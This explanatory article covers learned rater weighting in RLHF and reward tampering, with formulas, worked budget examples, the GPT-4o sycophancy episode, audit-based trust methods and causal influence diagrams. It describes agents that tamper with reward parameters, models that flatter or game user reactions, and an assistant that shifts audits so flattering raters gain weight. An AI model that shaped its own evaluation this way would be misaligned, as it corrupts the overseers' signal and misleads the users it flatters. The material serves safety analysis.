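# Learned rater weights and reward-function tampering: when an agent can influence whose feedback counts

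## What is rater weighting, and why do the weights define the reward function?

Rater weighting combines feedback from several people or models into one reward for a learning system, counting some raters more than others. Developers can set the weights by hand, or they can have the system estimate how reliable each rater is and set the weights from that estimate. Either way, the weights are part of the rule that computes the reward, and training pushes the system towards whatever raises that reward. When the weights are learned, the evidence about who is reliable comes at least partly from feedback on the system's own outputs. The system may therefore come to influence whose feedback counts, and so the standard by which its own behaviour is judged. This is a possible case of what AI safety researchers call reward tampering, which is roughly an agent's interference with the process that is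 supposed to score it.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from scores. In each state, the agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply these terms to language models: the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the policy is the model's probability of producing each response to a given prompt. Many training methods treat prompts as independent of one another and maximise the expected reward of one response.

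In a video game the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers take the reward from judgements instead. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second program that gives any response a number $r$, so that the probability of a person preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is

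$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to pick either response, and a gap of 2 means that they pick the higher-scoring one about 88 per cent of the time. The agent then trains to maximise the reward model's score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its initial behaviour. Another AI model can replace the people, so "rater" here means either.

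Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three things that people commonly call "the reward". The intended reward is what the designers would give if they could state what they want. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The implemented reward function is the rule that currently turns outcomes into observed reward, typically a program running on a nearby computer. Training raises the observed reward, but it raises the intended reward only to the extent that the implemented function tracks it.

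### The weighted sum

Suppose there are $M$ raters. Rater $m$ gives an output the rating $y_m$ and has a rater weight $w_m$, the share of that rater's feedback in the combined reward. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The combined reward is

$$r = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, y_m.$$

*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) uses this sum for an agent that learns how much to trust each of its evaluators. Every weight starts at $1/M$, so the sum is initially a plain average. Averaging is still a choice of weights, although developers who average rarely think of it as one.

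Suppose a user asks an assistant to look over a budget that contains an arithmetic error. The correcting answer points out the error, while the pleasing answer praises the budget and doesn't mention it. Two raters score each answer from 0 to 10. Rater A redoes the sums before scoring, and rater B goes by how the answer feels to read.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Reward at weights 0.5 (A) and 0.5 (B) | Reward at weights 0.2 (A) and 0.8 (B) |
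| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting answer | 8 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Pleasing answer | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.6 |

Both reward columns use the same answers and the same ratings from each rater. Changing only the weights reverses which answer gets the higher reward. An agent trained with the equal weights learns to correct budgets, while one trained with the other weights learns to praise them.

The flip happens at a definite point. If $w$ is the weight on rater A, the correcting answer scores $6 + 2w$ and the pleasing answer scores $9 - 7w$, and the two are equal at $w = 1/3$. Moving A's weight from 0.5 to 0.4 narrows the gap and leaves the better-scoring answer where it was. Moving it from 0.34 to 0.33 reverses the lesson of training. (If both raters had preferred the same answer, no choice of weights could have reversed the order, since a weighted average of positive differences is positive.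 Weights can decide the order only where raters disagree about it.)

Suppose rater A's ratings equal the intended reward. When the weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.8, the highest available observed reward rises from 7.0 to 7.6. Someone tracking only the observed reward would see an improvement, even though the intended reward of the top-scoring answer falls from 8 to 2.

It is tempting to think of the weights as bookkeeping about people, which sits in a table somewhere while the "real" reward function sits in the code. The formalism of Everitt and colleagues leaves no room for that distinction. They write the reward in state $S$ as $R(S; \Theta)$, where $\Theta$ stands for the reward parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix which reward function is in force. Their running example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives

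$$R = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal}).$$

With $\Theta_{\text{diamond}} = 1$ and $\Theta_{\text{rock}} = -1$, this line of code rewards an agent for gathering diamonds. Swapping the two values makes the same code reward gathering rocks. The rater sum has the same form, with ratings in place of counts and rater weights in place of the two parameters. Two rules that assign different rewards to the same output are different reward functions, regardless of where the system stores the values that differ. The weights are therefore parameters of the reward function and define it as much as its code does.

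The analogy is imperfect because a count of diamonds is a fact about the grid, whereas a rating comes from a person the agent can also affect. The implemented reward function consists of the ratings and the weights together, and a change in either can change the observed reward. An agent that gets a 10 from rater B through more flattery is working within the rule, but if its behaviour raises rater B's weight to 0.8, it has changed the rule for every later output.

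### Developers changing the mix: GPT-4o in April 2025

Developers often change reward weights, and one such change went wrong publicly in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April OpenAI responded by patching the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began a full return to the previous version.

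The fullest account of the cause is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe, and whether users like them. The company wrote that this set of signals, "and their relative weighting", shapes the trained model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

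That was an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The case shows only that people at OpenAI changed the mix of reward signals, that the model did nothing to cause the change, and that the company's explanation of the resulting behaviour relies on the relative influence of those signals.

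Giving one signal more weight reduces the relative influence of the others, even if their own weights stay the same. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model at Meta, identically except for the weight on a reward model that predicted whether users would leave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while helpfulness stayed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Helpfulness still fell from 70 per cent of the total weight in the first version to about 54 per cent in the third, because the total had grown from 1 to 1.3.

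In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, Love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent at the middle weight and by 28 per cent at the highest, while helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 per cent. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction in the training data, and the share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 per cent at the middle weight and 2.8 per cent at the highest. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user typed gibberish. The parallel with the rater sum is limited because each reward model scored its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three training tasks rather than adding up three ratings of the same answer.

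Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, and the results looked good. But those trials relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which came from the same kind of rater whose influence had just grown. Rater B would likewise call the pleasing answer an improvement, since B scores it 9 and the other answer 6. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead anyway.

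OpenAI's repair was to change the weights again. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. For GPT-5, it also added a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, according to a system card passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

### Why anyone learns the weights

A developer can set the weights for two raters by judgement, but this becomes impractical with hundreds of raters and a stream of new prompts. Treating all raters alike also causes problems. The basic preference model in RLHF assumes that all raters produce preferences by the same mechanism. As Liu and colleagues point out, they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and ignoring these differences can bias the reward. Some errors also skew in the same direction across many raters.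 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones, along with drift in the labels over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's own state during the work distort the labels, in which case the right weight for a rater could change within a day.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for raters who contradicted themselves. One had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such noise would average out in a large sample if it had no direction, but in a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. In the small samples typical of RLHF, dropping the most inconsistent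 raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Averaging over everyone had given unstable judgements the same weight as stable ones, which made the result more permissive.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict which raters would be inconsistent from their demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits, but these explained little or nothing. This is a good argument for learning the weights, because if screening raters in advance does not work, their reliability has to be estimated from their record. The researchers leave open whether such weighting produces better reward models. A rater can also be consistent without being accurate. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check but may be answering a different question from the one the designers intended.

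The other argument for learned weights is that a plain average can follow a biased majority. Ghasemi and Crowley model each rating as the true reward plus a systematic bias and random noise. Averaging over many raters removes the noise but not a bias that most of them share. In one of their simulations, an agent moves through a grid with a goal, some lava and a "candy" square. Four raters in five report +10 for the candy, whose true reward is −0.1, and −1 for the lava, whose true reward is −50. Leaving noise aside, the plain average is about +8 for the candy and −11 for the lava. The agent that used the average settled on the candy. So did one that used the median, a common defence against outliers, because the honest raters were the outliers here. More data does not help, because an agent that learns the averaged signal well picks the wrong action almost every time and so loses true reward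 at nearly every step.

These raters were scripts with biases that the researchers chose, so the simulation shows that the failure can happen, but not how often real rating pools look like this. The same arithmetic applies to the budget example. If four people who rate as B does replace rater B, and all five raters are averaged equally, rater A has a weight of 0.2. The pleasing answer then wins, 7.6 to 6.4, even though nobody decided that it should.

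A learned weight is based on a trust estimate, which is a measure of a rater's reliability estimated from data. Because some disagreement between raters is honest, these estimates partly determine whose values the reward expresses. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target as an open problem, with options including an average preference, a subgroup's preference, a personal preference or some robust combination. Each update to the learned weights provides a working answer to this question.

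It also needs evidence to do so, and the only evidence of raters' reliability is the ratings they give. In the budget example, a run of answers in which the arithmetic matters would quickly reveal that rater B is unreliable, but if the answers contained nothing to correct, B might look as trustworthy as A, or more so. The agent writes those answers, so its own outputs supply the evidence on which its raters' weights depend. How does this affect the reward function and the agent's behaviour?

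## How are rater weights learned, and where does the agent's behaviour enter?

The agent's influence over rater weights depends on what the system counts as evidence of a rater's reliability. Every update rule compares a rater's feedback with a reference, which can be the learner's own output, the other raters' feedback, or a signal from outside. The agent's behaviour can shift that reference or change which cases the comparison covers.

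### Agreement with the learner

The simplest yardstick is the learner itself. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, worked on software that sorts documents such as news articles and support emails. Office staff who receive a document can send back a corrected label, and the classifier then trains on the corrections. Each document goes to only one person, so there is no second opinion to check against. The trust score of user $i$ is therefore

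$$T(i) = \frac{\text{number of times user } i\text{'s label matched the classifier's}}{\text{number of labels from user } i}.$$

The classifier trains only on labels from users whose score is above a cut-off, which can be a fixed number or the average score.

In one simulation, four users always gave the true label and a fifth was confused in a consistent way, for example filing every medical email under computer graphics. With the average as the cut-off, the filtered classifier did as well on Reuters news stories as a benchmark that was given the reliable users in advance. On newsgroup emails it did worse than the benchmark, and occasionally worse than a classifier that accepted every label. Lockhart and colleagues conjecture from the records of the runs that the classifier's early mistakes caused this. When the classifier mislabels an item, a user who labelled it correctly is given a mismatch,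 which can push that user below the average. The classifier then stops learning from someone who could have corrected it, so its errors can compound.

The users in this simulation responded to the true label and ignored the classifier's. Their trust scores still depended on the classifier's behaviour because every comparison included its output.

A method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) carries the idea into reinforcement learning, with the reward model as the yardstick. Each rater $k$ has a trust value $\alpha_k$, which can be negative, and training fits these values together with the reward model $R$. When a rater compares two stretches of behaviour, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the method predicts the verdict from

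$$\alpha_k \left( R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2) \right).$$

A rater's trust rises when their feedback agrees with the reward the model currently encodes, moves towards zero when the two are unrelated, and falls below zero when they are consistently opposed. A rater with negative trust still contributes, but every verdict they give is reversed.

Replacing $R$ by $-R$ and every $\alpha_k$ by $-\alpha_k$ leaves each product in the formula unchanged, so the same feedback supports two opposite reward functions equally well. To learn the right one, the method needs most raters to be reliable. In the budget example, a reward model that had already learned to favour praise would give rater B positive trust and count rater A's verdicts in reverse. The agent affects the learned weights indirectly here, through the stretches of its behaviour that the raters compare.

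### Agreement among raters

Developers can instead compare the raters with one another. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, treats both the truth and the raters' error rates as unknown. It alternates between using the error rates to estimate the truth and updating each rater's error rate based on how often they disagree with that estimate.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a version of it for preferences between language model responses. Let $y_{ij}$ be rater $j$'s verdict on comparison $i$, and let $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ be the probability that rater $j$ gives verdict $k$ when the true verdict is $t$. The first step takes the current error rates and computes the probability that the truth on comparison $i$ is $t$:

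$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}},$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common verdict $t$ is overall. The second step takes those probabilities as given and recomputes the error rates:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\, \mathbb{1}[y_{ij} = k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}.$$

The procedure repeats both steps until the numbers settle. A rater's reliability score is the average probability of giving the right verdict.

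This method follows a biased majority. In the earlier pool, four raters like B prefer the pleasing answer and one rater, A, prefers the correcting one. If the method starts by assuming that every rater is right 80 per cent of the time and that either answer is equally likely to be better, each vote multiplies the odds by 4. A margin of three votes then gives odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5 per cent, that the pleasing answer is better. If the raters split this way on every comparison, the second step estimates that the four are right 98.5 per cent of the time and A 1.5 per cent. From the next pass onwards, the method treats A's vote for an answer as strong evidence against it.

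The votes fit equally well with the opposite interpretation, that A is right and the other four are reliably wrong. (This is the same symmetry as swapping $R$ for $-R$.) The method reaches the majority's interpretation because it starts closer to it, and no number of further votes of this kind would distinguish the two.

Ghasemi and Crowley measured the failure in a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Dawid and Skene's method did very well with 20 per cent of the raters biased, showed early signs of failure at 40 per cent, and collapsed at 60 per cent. At 80 per cent it lost intended reward at the same steady rate as a plain average.

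The agent's output isn't the yardstick in these methods, but it can still determine the cases. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, run a rule of this kind inside the training loop. After an action, several trainers say whether it was the best one available. The system combines their verdicts, weighted by trust, and treats the result as correct. Trainers who matched it gain positive evidence $\alpha$, and the others gain negative evidence $\beta$. With a starting trust of one half, a trainer's trust works out as

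$$P = \frac{\alpha + 1}{\alpha + \beta + 2}.$$

The system updates its trust in the trainers by an amount equal to its confidence in their combined verdict, so a lopsided vote changes trust more than a close one. The method assumes that more than half of the trainers do better than guessing. In a small grid world, an agent with five simulated trainers who were right 70 per cent of the time on average got about 90 per cent of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70 per cent with a single trainer.

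The trainers mostly judge what the agent does in the states it reaches, so its route through the grid determines which disagreements go into their records. This could not have had much effect in these tests, because each simulated trainer was right with the same probability everywhere. It would matter for a trainer who judged well near the cliffs and badly in the open, because that trainer's score would depend partly on where the agent had been.

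### Weights fitted to a fixed dataset

Developers can close this channel during a training run by fixing the weights before it starts. Huang and colleagues fit their reliability scores to an existing set of comparisons. One of their two datasets holds 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, whose scores averaged 0.646. The lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very little, so a low score in this dataset often reflected limited data rather than poor judgement.

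The scores then help to decide which response counts as preferred, and they give a comparison more weight when reliable raters agree on it. The method also labelled 29 per cent of comparisons as ties, up from 12 per cent with an unweighted vote, and training leaves ties out. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 46.6 per cent of its contests on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 43.7 per cent without the reliability weighting.

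The policy cannot change these scores during the run, because the responses, verdicts and scores are all fixed before it begins. It can affect them across runs if developers collect new comparisons of the trained model's responses and refit the scores, because the new scores then depend on how the model behaved. Huang and colleagues trained on a single fixed round of data, so their results don't show how large that effect would be.

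A fixed dataset does not guarantee fixed weights, however. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give a weight $w$ to each comparison, not to each rater, and recompute it during training from the policy's own preferences. If $p$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the recorded verdict, they model the chance of seeing that verdict as

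$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p).$$

A weight of 1 keeps a comparison's label, ½ ignores it, and 0 reverses it. A comparison keeps its full weight if the policy agrees with it or contradicts it only mildly, and stronger contradiction lowers the weight. This applies Lockhart's yardstick to single judgements, and here the policy does change the weights within a run. The two-way ambiguity also returns, because reversing every label and replacing every $w$ by $1-w$ leaves the objective unchanged. Luo and colleagues therefore start from an ordinary fit that treats all the labels as correct.

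The method worked well against random errors. With 30 per cent of the labels flipped, a separate reward model preferred the responses of a model trained with the method to those of a model trained on clean labels 55 per cent of the time. With ordinary training on the same flipped labels, the figure was 34.5 per cent. But the method detected only about 30 per cent of the flipped labels, and it also marked down 11 to 13 per cent of the correct ones. Random flips are also an easy test, because they don't teach the policy any consistent wrong preference. If most of the labels came from raters like B, the policy would learn B's preferences first, and A's labels would then be treated as suspect.

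### Audits against an outside signal

All of these rules can go wrong when a bias is common enough, because they have nothing outside the feedback to check it against. Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), which Ghasemi and Crowley proposed in February 2026, adds an outside check. They assume that some facts, such as whether the agent has broken a safety constraint, are easy to verify even though the full intended reward is not.

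At each step the agent acts and every rater $m$ gives a rating $y_m$. With a small probability, 0.1 in the main tests, the system also audits the step by looking up a signal $z$ for that state and action. Each rater's loss is the distance between the rating and the signal,

$$\ell_m = |y_m - z|,$$

and the weights change by

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\, e^{-\eta \ell_m},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed. The system then divides every weight by their total so that they add up to 1 again, and uses the new weights to compute the reward. Between audits the weights stay where they are.

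In the budget example, suppose the audit signal equals the intended reward, which for both answers is rater A's rating. A's loss is then 0 on either answer. The weights start equal, and $\eta = 0.5$. If an audit falls on the correcting answer, B's loss is 2, so B's weight is multiplied by $e^{-1}$ and A's share of the total weight rises to 0.73. If it falls on the pleasing answer, B's loss is 7 and A's share rises to 0.97.

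The losses add up in the exponent, so a modest but steady difference between raters is enough to decide the outcome. Ghasemi and Crowley call the condition they need informational dominance. Let $l_m$ be rater $m$'s expected audit loss. Truthful raters dominate if the best of the biased raters still has a higher expected loss than the worst of the truthful ones, by some margin $\gamma > 0$:

$$\min_{\text{biased}} l_m - \max_{\text{truthful}} l_m \ge \gamma.$$

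The total weight of the biased raters after $t$ audits is then at most

$$W_{\text{bias}}(t) \le \frac{\text{number of biased raters}}{\text{number of truthful raters}}\; e^{-\eta\gamma t}.$$

Eight biased raters start with a 4 to 1 advantage over two truthful ones, and being in the majority gives them no other advantage. With $\eta = 0.5$ and a margin of 1, the bound falls below 1 per cent after 12 audits, or about 120 steps at an audit probability of 0.1.

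The researchers tested ESA in three simulated settings, each with 80 per cent of the raters biased.

| Test | What the biased raters did | Random seeds | Plain average | ESA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid world | Praised the candy square and played down the lava | 10 | Settled on the candy | Suppressed the biased raters and recovered the safe route |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Penalised movement | 5 | Stood still | Hopped at a speed above 2.0, level with an agent trained on the true reward |
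| Bandit with ten options | Favoured the wrong option | 20 | Kept losing intended reward at a steady rate | Losses levelled off |

The results all agree, but their significance depends on the quality of the audit signal. For the Hopper robot, the description of the method mentions a "Progress Axiom", a check on whether the robot moves forward when it makes an effort. But the list of settings for the same test gives the audit signal as the latent reward, which is the true reward. If a crude progress check could take weight away from eight raters in ten, the method would be useful to people who have only crude checks. If the system could look up the true reward at one step in ten, the test shows only that the update rule works when somebody already has the right answer.

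When every rater in the bandit experiments was biased, ESA did no better than the naive baseline, as theory predicts. Ghasemi and Crowley describe all the weights as going to zero in this case, but weights that must add up to 1 can't all go to zero. Audits of this kind rank the raters against each other, so the least bad rater keeps a large weight however bad it is.

A theorem in the same paper covers raters who know about the audits and adapt. Suppose the audit signal is right on average, with a typical error of $\sigma$. A truthful rater has an expected loss of $\sigma$. A rater whose ratings are off by $\delta$ on average has an expected loss of at least $\delta - \sigma$, which can be as low as a truthful rater's only if $\delta - \sigma \le \sigma$, or $\delta \le 2\sigma$. Raters who are off by more than $2\sigma$ lose their influence exponentially fast. In the simulations, adaptive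 raters reduced their bias to almost nothing.

The theorem is less reassuring if the audit is noisy or the decision is close. With $\sigma = 1$, rater B could keep giving the correcting answer a 6 instead of an 8. The theorem is also only about averages, and a rater with a small average error can still be badly wrong in a few kinds of case.

### Trust that depends on the case

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, take up that problem in a paper from March. Their raters may be honest about mathematics and flattering about politics, so a single weight per rater is the wrong kind of object. The system describes each case by a list of numbers $x$ and learns a separate trust function for every rater,

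$$\hat{w}_m(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_m \cdot x}},$$

where the learned numbers $\theta_m$ determine where that rater's feedback counts. The audit here is a yes-or-no question: was the action that the agent just chose actually good? A rater passes if the rating roughly matches the answer, and the system adjusts $\theta_m$ to predict who will pass on which cases.

The simulation used ten raters. Two were honest, three told the truth half the time and inverted it the other half, and five were yes-men who rated everything about 1.0, the top score. The honest pair ended up with 60 to 80 per cent of the weight and the yes-men with about 15 per cent. The agent's total loss of intended reward levelled off at around 100, whereas an agent that used the median rating lost more than 1,900. Auditing 5 per cent of the steps worked about as well as auditing all of them, but the trust functions did not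 settle when less than 1 per cent were audited.

The paper also proves that trusting a biased rater adds a bias to the reward estimate that no amount of data removes, whereas distrusting an honest rater adds no bias and only reduces the data behind the estimate. With less data, the estimate is noisier and the agent learns more slowly. A designer who accepts this should distrust a rater when in doubt.

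That advice needs a qualification, because the proof considers each mistake separately. The algorithm normalises its trust scores before combining the ratings, so any weight an honest rater loses goes to the others. With two raters, cutting A's weight therefore raises the other rater's, and cutting it far enough makes the pleasing answer win.

### The policy chooses what the audits see

Audits look like the best protected of these rules, since the signal comes from neither the learner nor the raters. But in both of Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithms the agent acts first, and the audit then checks the ratings of that action. The agent cannot alter the answer to an audit question, but its policy affects which questions come up. If $\pi$ is the policy, a rater's expected loss is really

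$$L_m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\, |y_m(s,a) - z(s,a)|,$$

an average over the states and actions that the policy produces. The margin $\gamma$ in the dominance condition then depends on the policy too, and raters who dominate under one policy need not dominate under another. This is an inference from the algorithms. Neither paper draws it, and both treat the raters, not the agent, as the party that might behave strategically.

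In the grid world, the paper specifies the audit as a safety constraint, which exposes the biased raters when the agent steps into lava. Their ratings of the lava are off by 49, and with $\eta = 0.5$ one such audit cuts their weight to less than a ten-billionth of what it was. If the agent never enters the lava, it never triggers that audit, and the raters who lie about lava keep the influence they use to praise the candy. In the experiment the agent began by moving at random, which would have taken it into the lava early on. A more cautious agent might have trusted the biased raters for longer.

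Something similar applies to the yes-men in the contextual bandit. A rater who always gives the top score passes the audit exactly when the chosen action is good. The yes-men's pass rate therefore equals the agent's success rate, and a better agent makes them look more reliable. (Their weight stayed low in the simulation, so any such effect was small there.)

The budget example shows a complete reversal if the assistant also writes covering notes, which contain no sums. Rater A has nothing to check in the notes and underrates them, while B judges tone well.

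| Audited output | Audit signal | Rater A's rating | Rater B's rating | A's loss | B's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting answer | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Pleasing answer | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Covering note | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Let $s$ be the share of audits that fall on covering notes. If the assistant corrects budgets whenever it reviews them, A's average loss is $3s$ and B's is $2(1-s)$, so weight shifts to B once notes make up more than 40 per cent of the audits. The assistant has some influence over that share. For instance, it could end every budget review by offering to write the covering note. Every rating and audit signal in the table would stay the same, but A, who checks the arithmetic, would lose influence over how the assistant handles arithmetic.

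The shift can also be quick. From equal weights, with $\eta = 0.5$, a single audited note lowers A's weight to 0.18, below the one third at which the pleasing answer starts to earn more. But once the assistant begins to please, an audited budget answer counts much more heavily against B than an audited note does against A, and one such audit would bring A back to 0.88. B would keep gaining weight while the assistant flatters people about their budgets only if more than 70 per cent of the audits fell on notes. A contextual trust function could do better by learning to weight A on budgets and B on notes, if the case descriptions distinguish the two tasks and enough audits fall on both. Whether the assistant has a reason to write more notes depends on how it plans and what its training rewards, not on these weight changes alone.

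## When does a learned trust estimate give the agent an incentive to change it?

An agent that can change its raters' weights has an incentive to do so only if the new weights would earn it more reward than the old ones. A causal diagram of the decision problem shows whether the agent's choices can affect its later reward through the weights. If they can, whether the agent gains depends on the numbers in the particular system.

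### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, in which nodes stand for variables and arrows run from causes to effects. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes it as a causal network with extra nodes for an agent's choices and for the scores it gets. The nodes come in three shapes:

- A circle is a chance node, which stands for a fact about the world such as the weather.
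- A square is a decision node, where the agent chooses an action.
- A diamond is a utility node, which holds a number. The agent tries to make the expected sum of these numbers as large as possible.

A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one variable may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it makes the choice. The agent can base a choice only on variables that have such a link to it.

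*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the students' test results. The lecturer wants good results, and so may gain by using the decision to change attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, and the lecturer would be glad to prevent it, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so this wish can't influence the choice.

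*Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* explains that it applies to whatever the agent is "both interested and able to control". The requirement that the agent be able to control the variable corrects an earlier definition, which required only that the agent would gain if it could set the variable at will. Carey and colleagues objected that, under the earlier definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

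Their own definition compares what happens with what would have happened if the decision had affected one variable differently. Let $D$ be the decision, $U$ the total utility and $X$ the variable in question. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would have had if the agent had chosen $d$. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took that value while the agent's actual choice had all its other effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, under every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some possible situation and some alternative $d$ for which

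$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D],$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the agent knows when it chooses. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, suggest picturing two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other has all the remaining effects. If the copy that works through $X$ affects the agent's utility, then $X$ is one of the agent's means of getting utility.

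With a single decision, there is a simple test for this on the graph. A diagram is compatible with an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. In the notation of *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022), $A \to B \to C$ is a directed path and $A \leftarrow B \to C$ is not. The direction matters because observing a variable can provide evidence about its causes, but changing the variable doesn't affect them. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain, but wetting the ground doesn't make it rain.

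The test can rule out an incentive but cannot confirm one. If no directed path exists, no choice of numbers could create an incentive. If a path exists, some choice of numbers would create one, but the numbers in the actual system may not, because an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means only that $Y$ may depend on $X$, and the formula for $Y$ may ignore $X$. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to show that an incentive is absent. The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is, which Everitt, Fox and colleagues leave to future work.

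The conclusion that an agent has no incentive to change the trust estimate depends on the diagram being accurate. Each missing arrow is an assumption about the world, and if the agent finds a route that the diagram omits, the conclusion fails.

### A reward function that the agent can change

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, the agent's action $A_t$ helps to determine the next state $S_{t+1}$, and a fixed rule turns each state into a reward. The agent can then affect its reward only by affecting the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues add a second route by making the rule a variable. At time $t$ the implemented reward function has parameters $\Theta_t$, which may differ from the intended parameters $\Theta_*$. The parameters for the next step come from the distribution

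$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t),$$

which covers the user's corrections as well as the agent's interference.

In their grid world of rocks and diamonds, the designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks. One tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the parameters switch to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Other tiles hold the parameters, and standing on one flips that parameter between −1 and +1. The designers expect the mistake to be corrected because they assume the agent will neither avoid the user's tile nor step on the parameter tiles.

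The agent gets more reward by breaking that assumption. A standard agent that acts optimally sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would observe a reward of 3 at each step, although the intended reward is −1.

The diagram of this problem contains two kinds of path from the first action to the next reward:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

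Everitt and colleagues want the agent to earn its reward only by changing the state, because the user benefits from changes in the state and rarely from changes in the reward function's parameters. But either kind of change can increase the reward, and an agent that maximises reward has no reason to prefer one over the other. They therefore conclude that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. One exception is a function that already gives every state the maximum reward, because no change could increase the reward further.

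They model an agent that acts in the same environment where the system computes its rewards. They expect many of the results to carry over in some form to training on data gathered in advance, but leave the details open.

### Rater weights in the diagram

In a system that learns how much to trust its raters, the rater weights $W$ replace $\Theta$. The diagram below shows audit-based weighting of the kind Ghasemi and Crowley proposed, with time reduced to a first step and a later one.

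| Node | Kind | What it stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $A_1$ | Decision | What the agent does first |
| $Y_1$ | Chance | The raters' ratings of $A_1$ |
| $Z_1$ | Chance | The audit signal for $A_1$ |
| $W_2$ | Chance | The rater weights after the audit |
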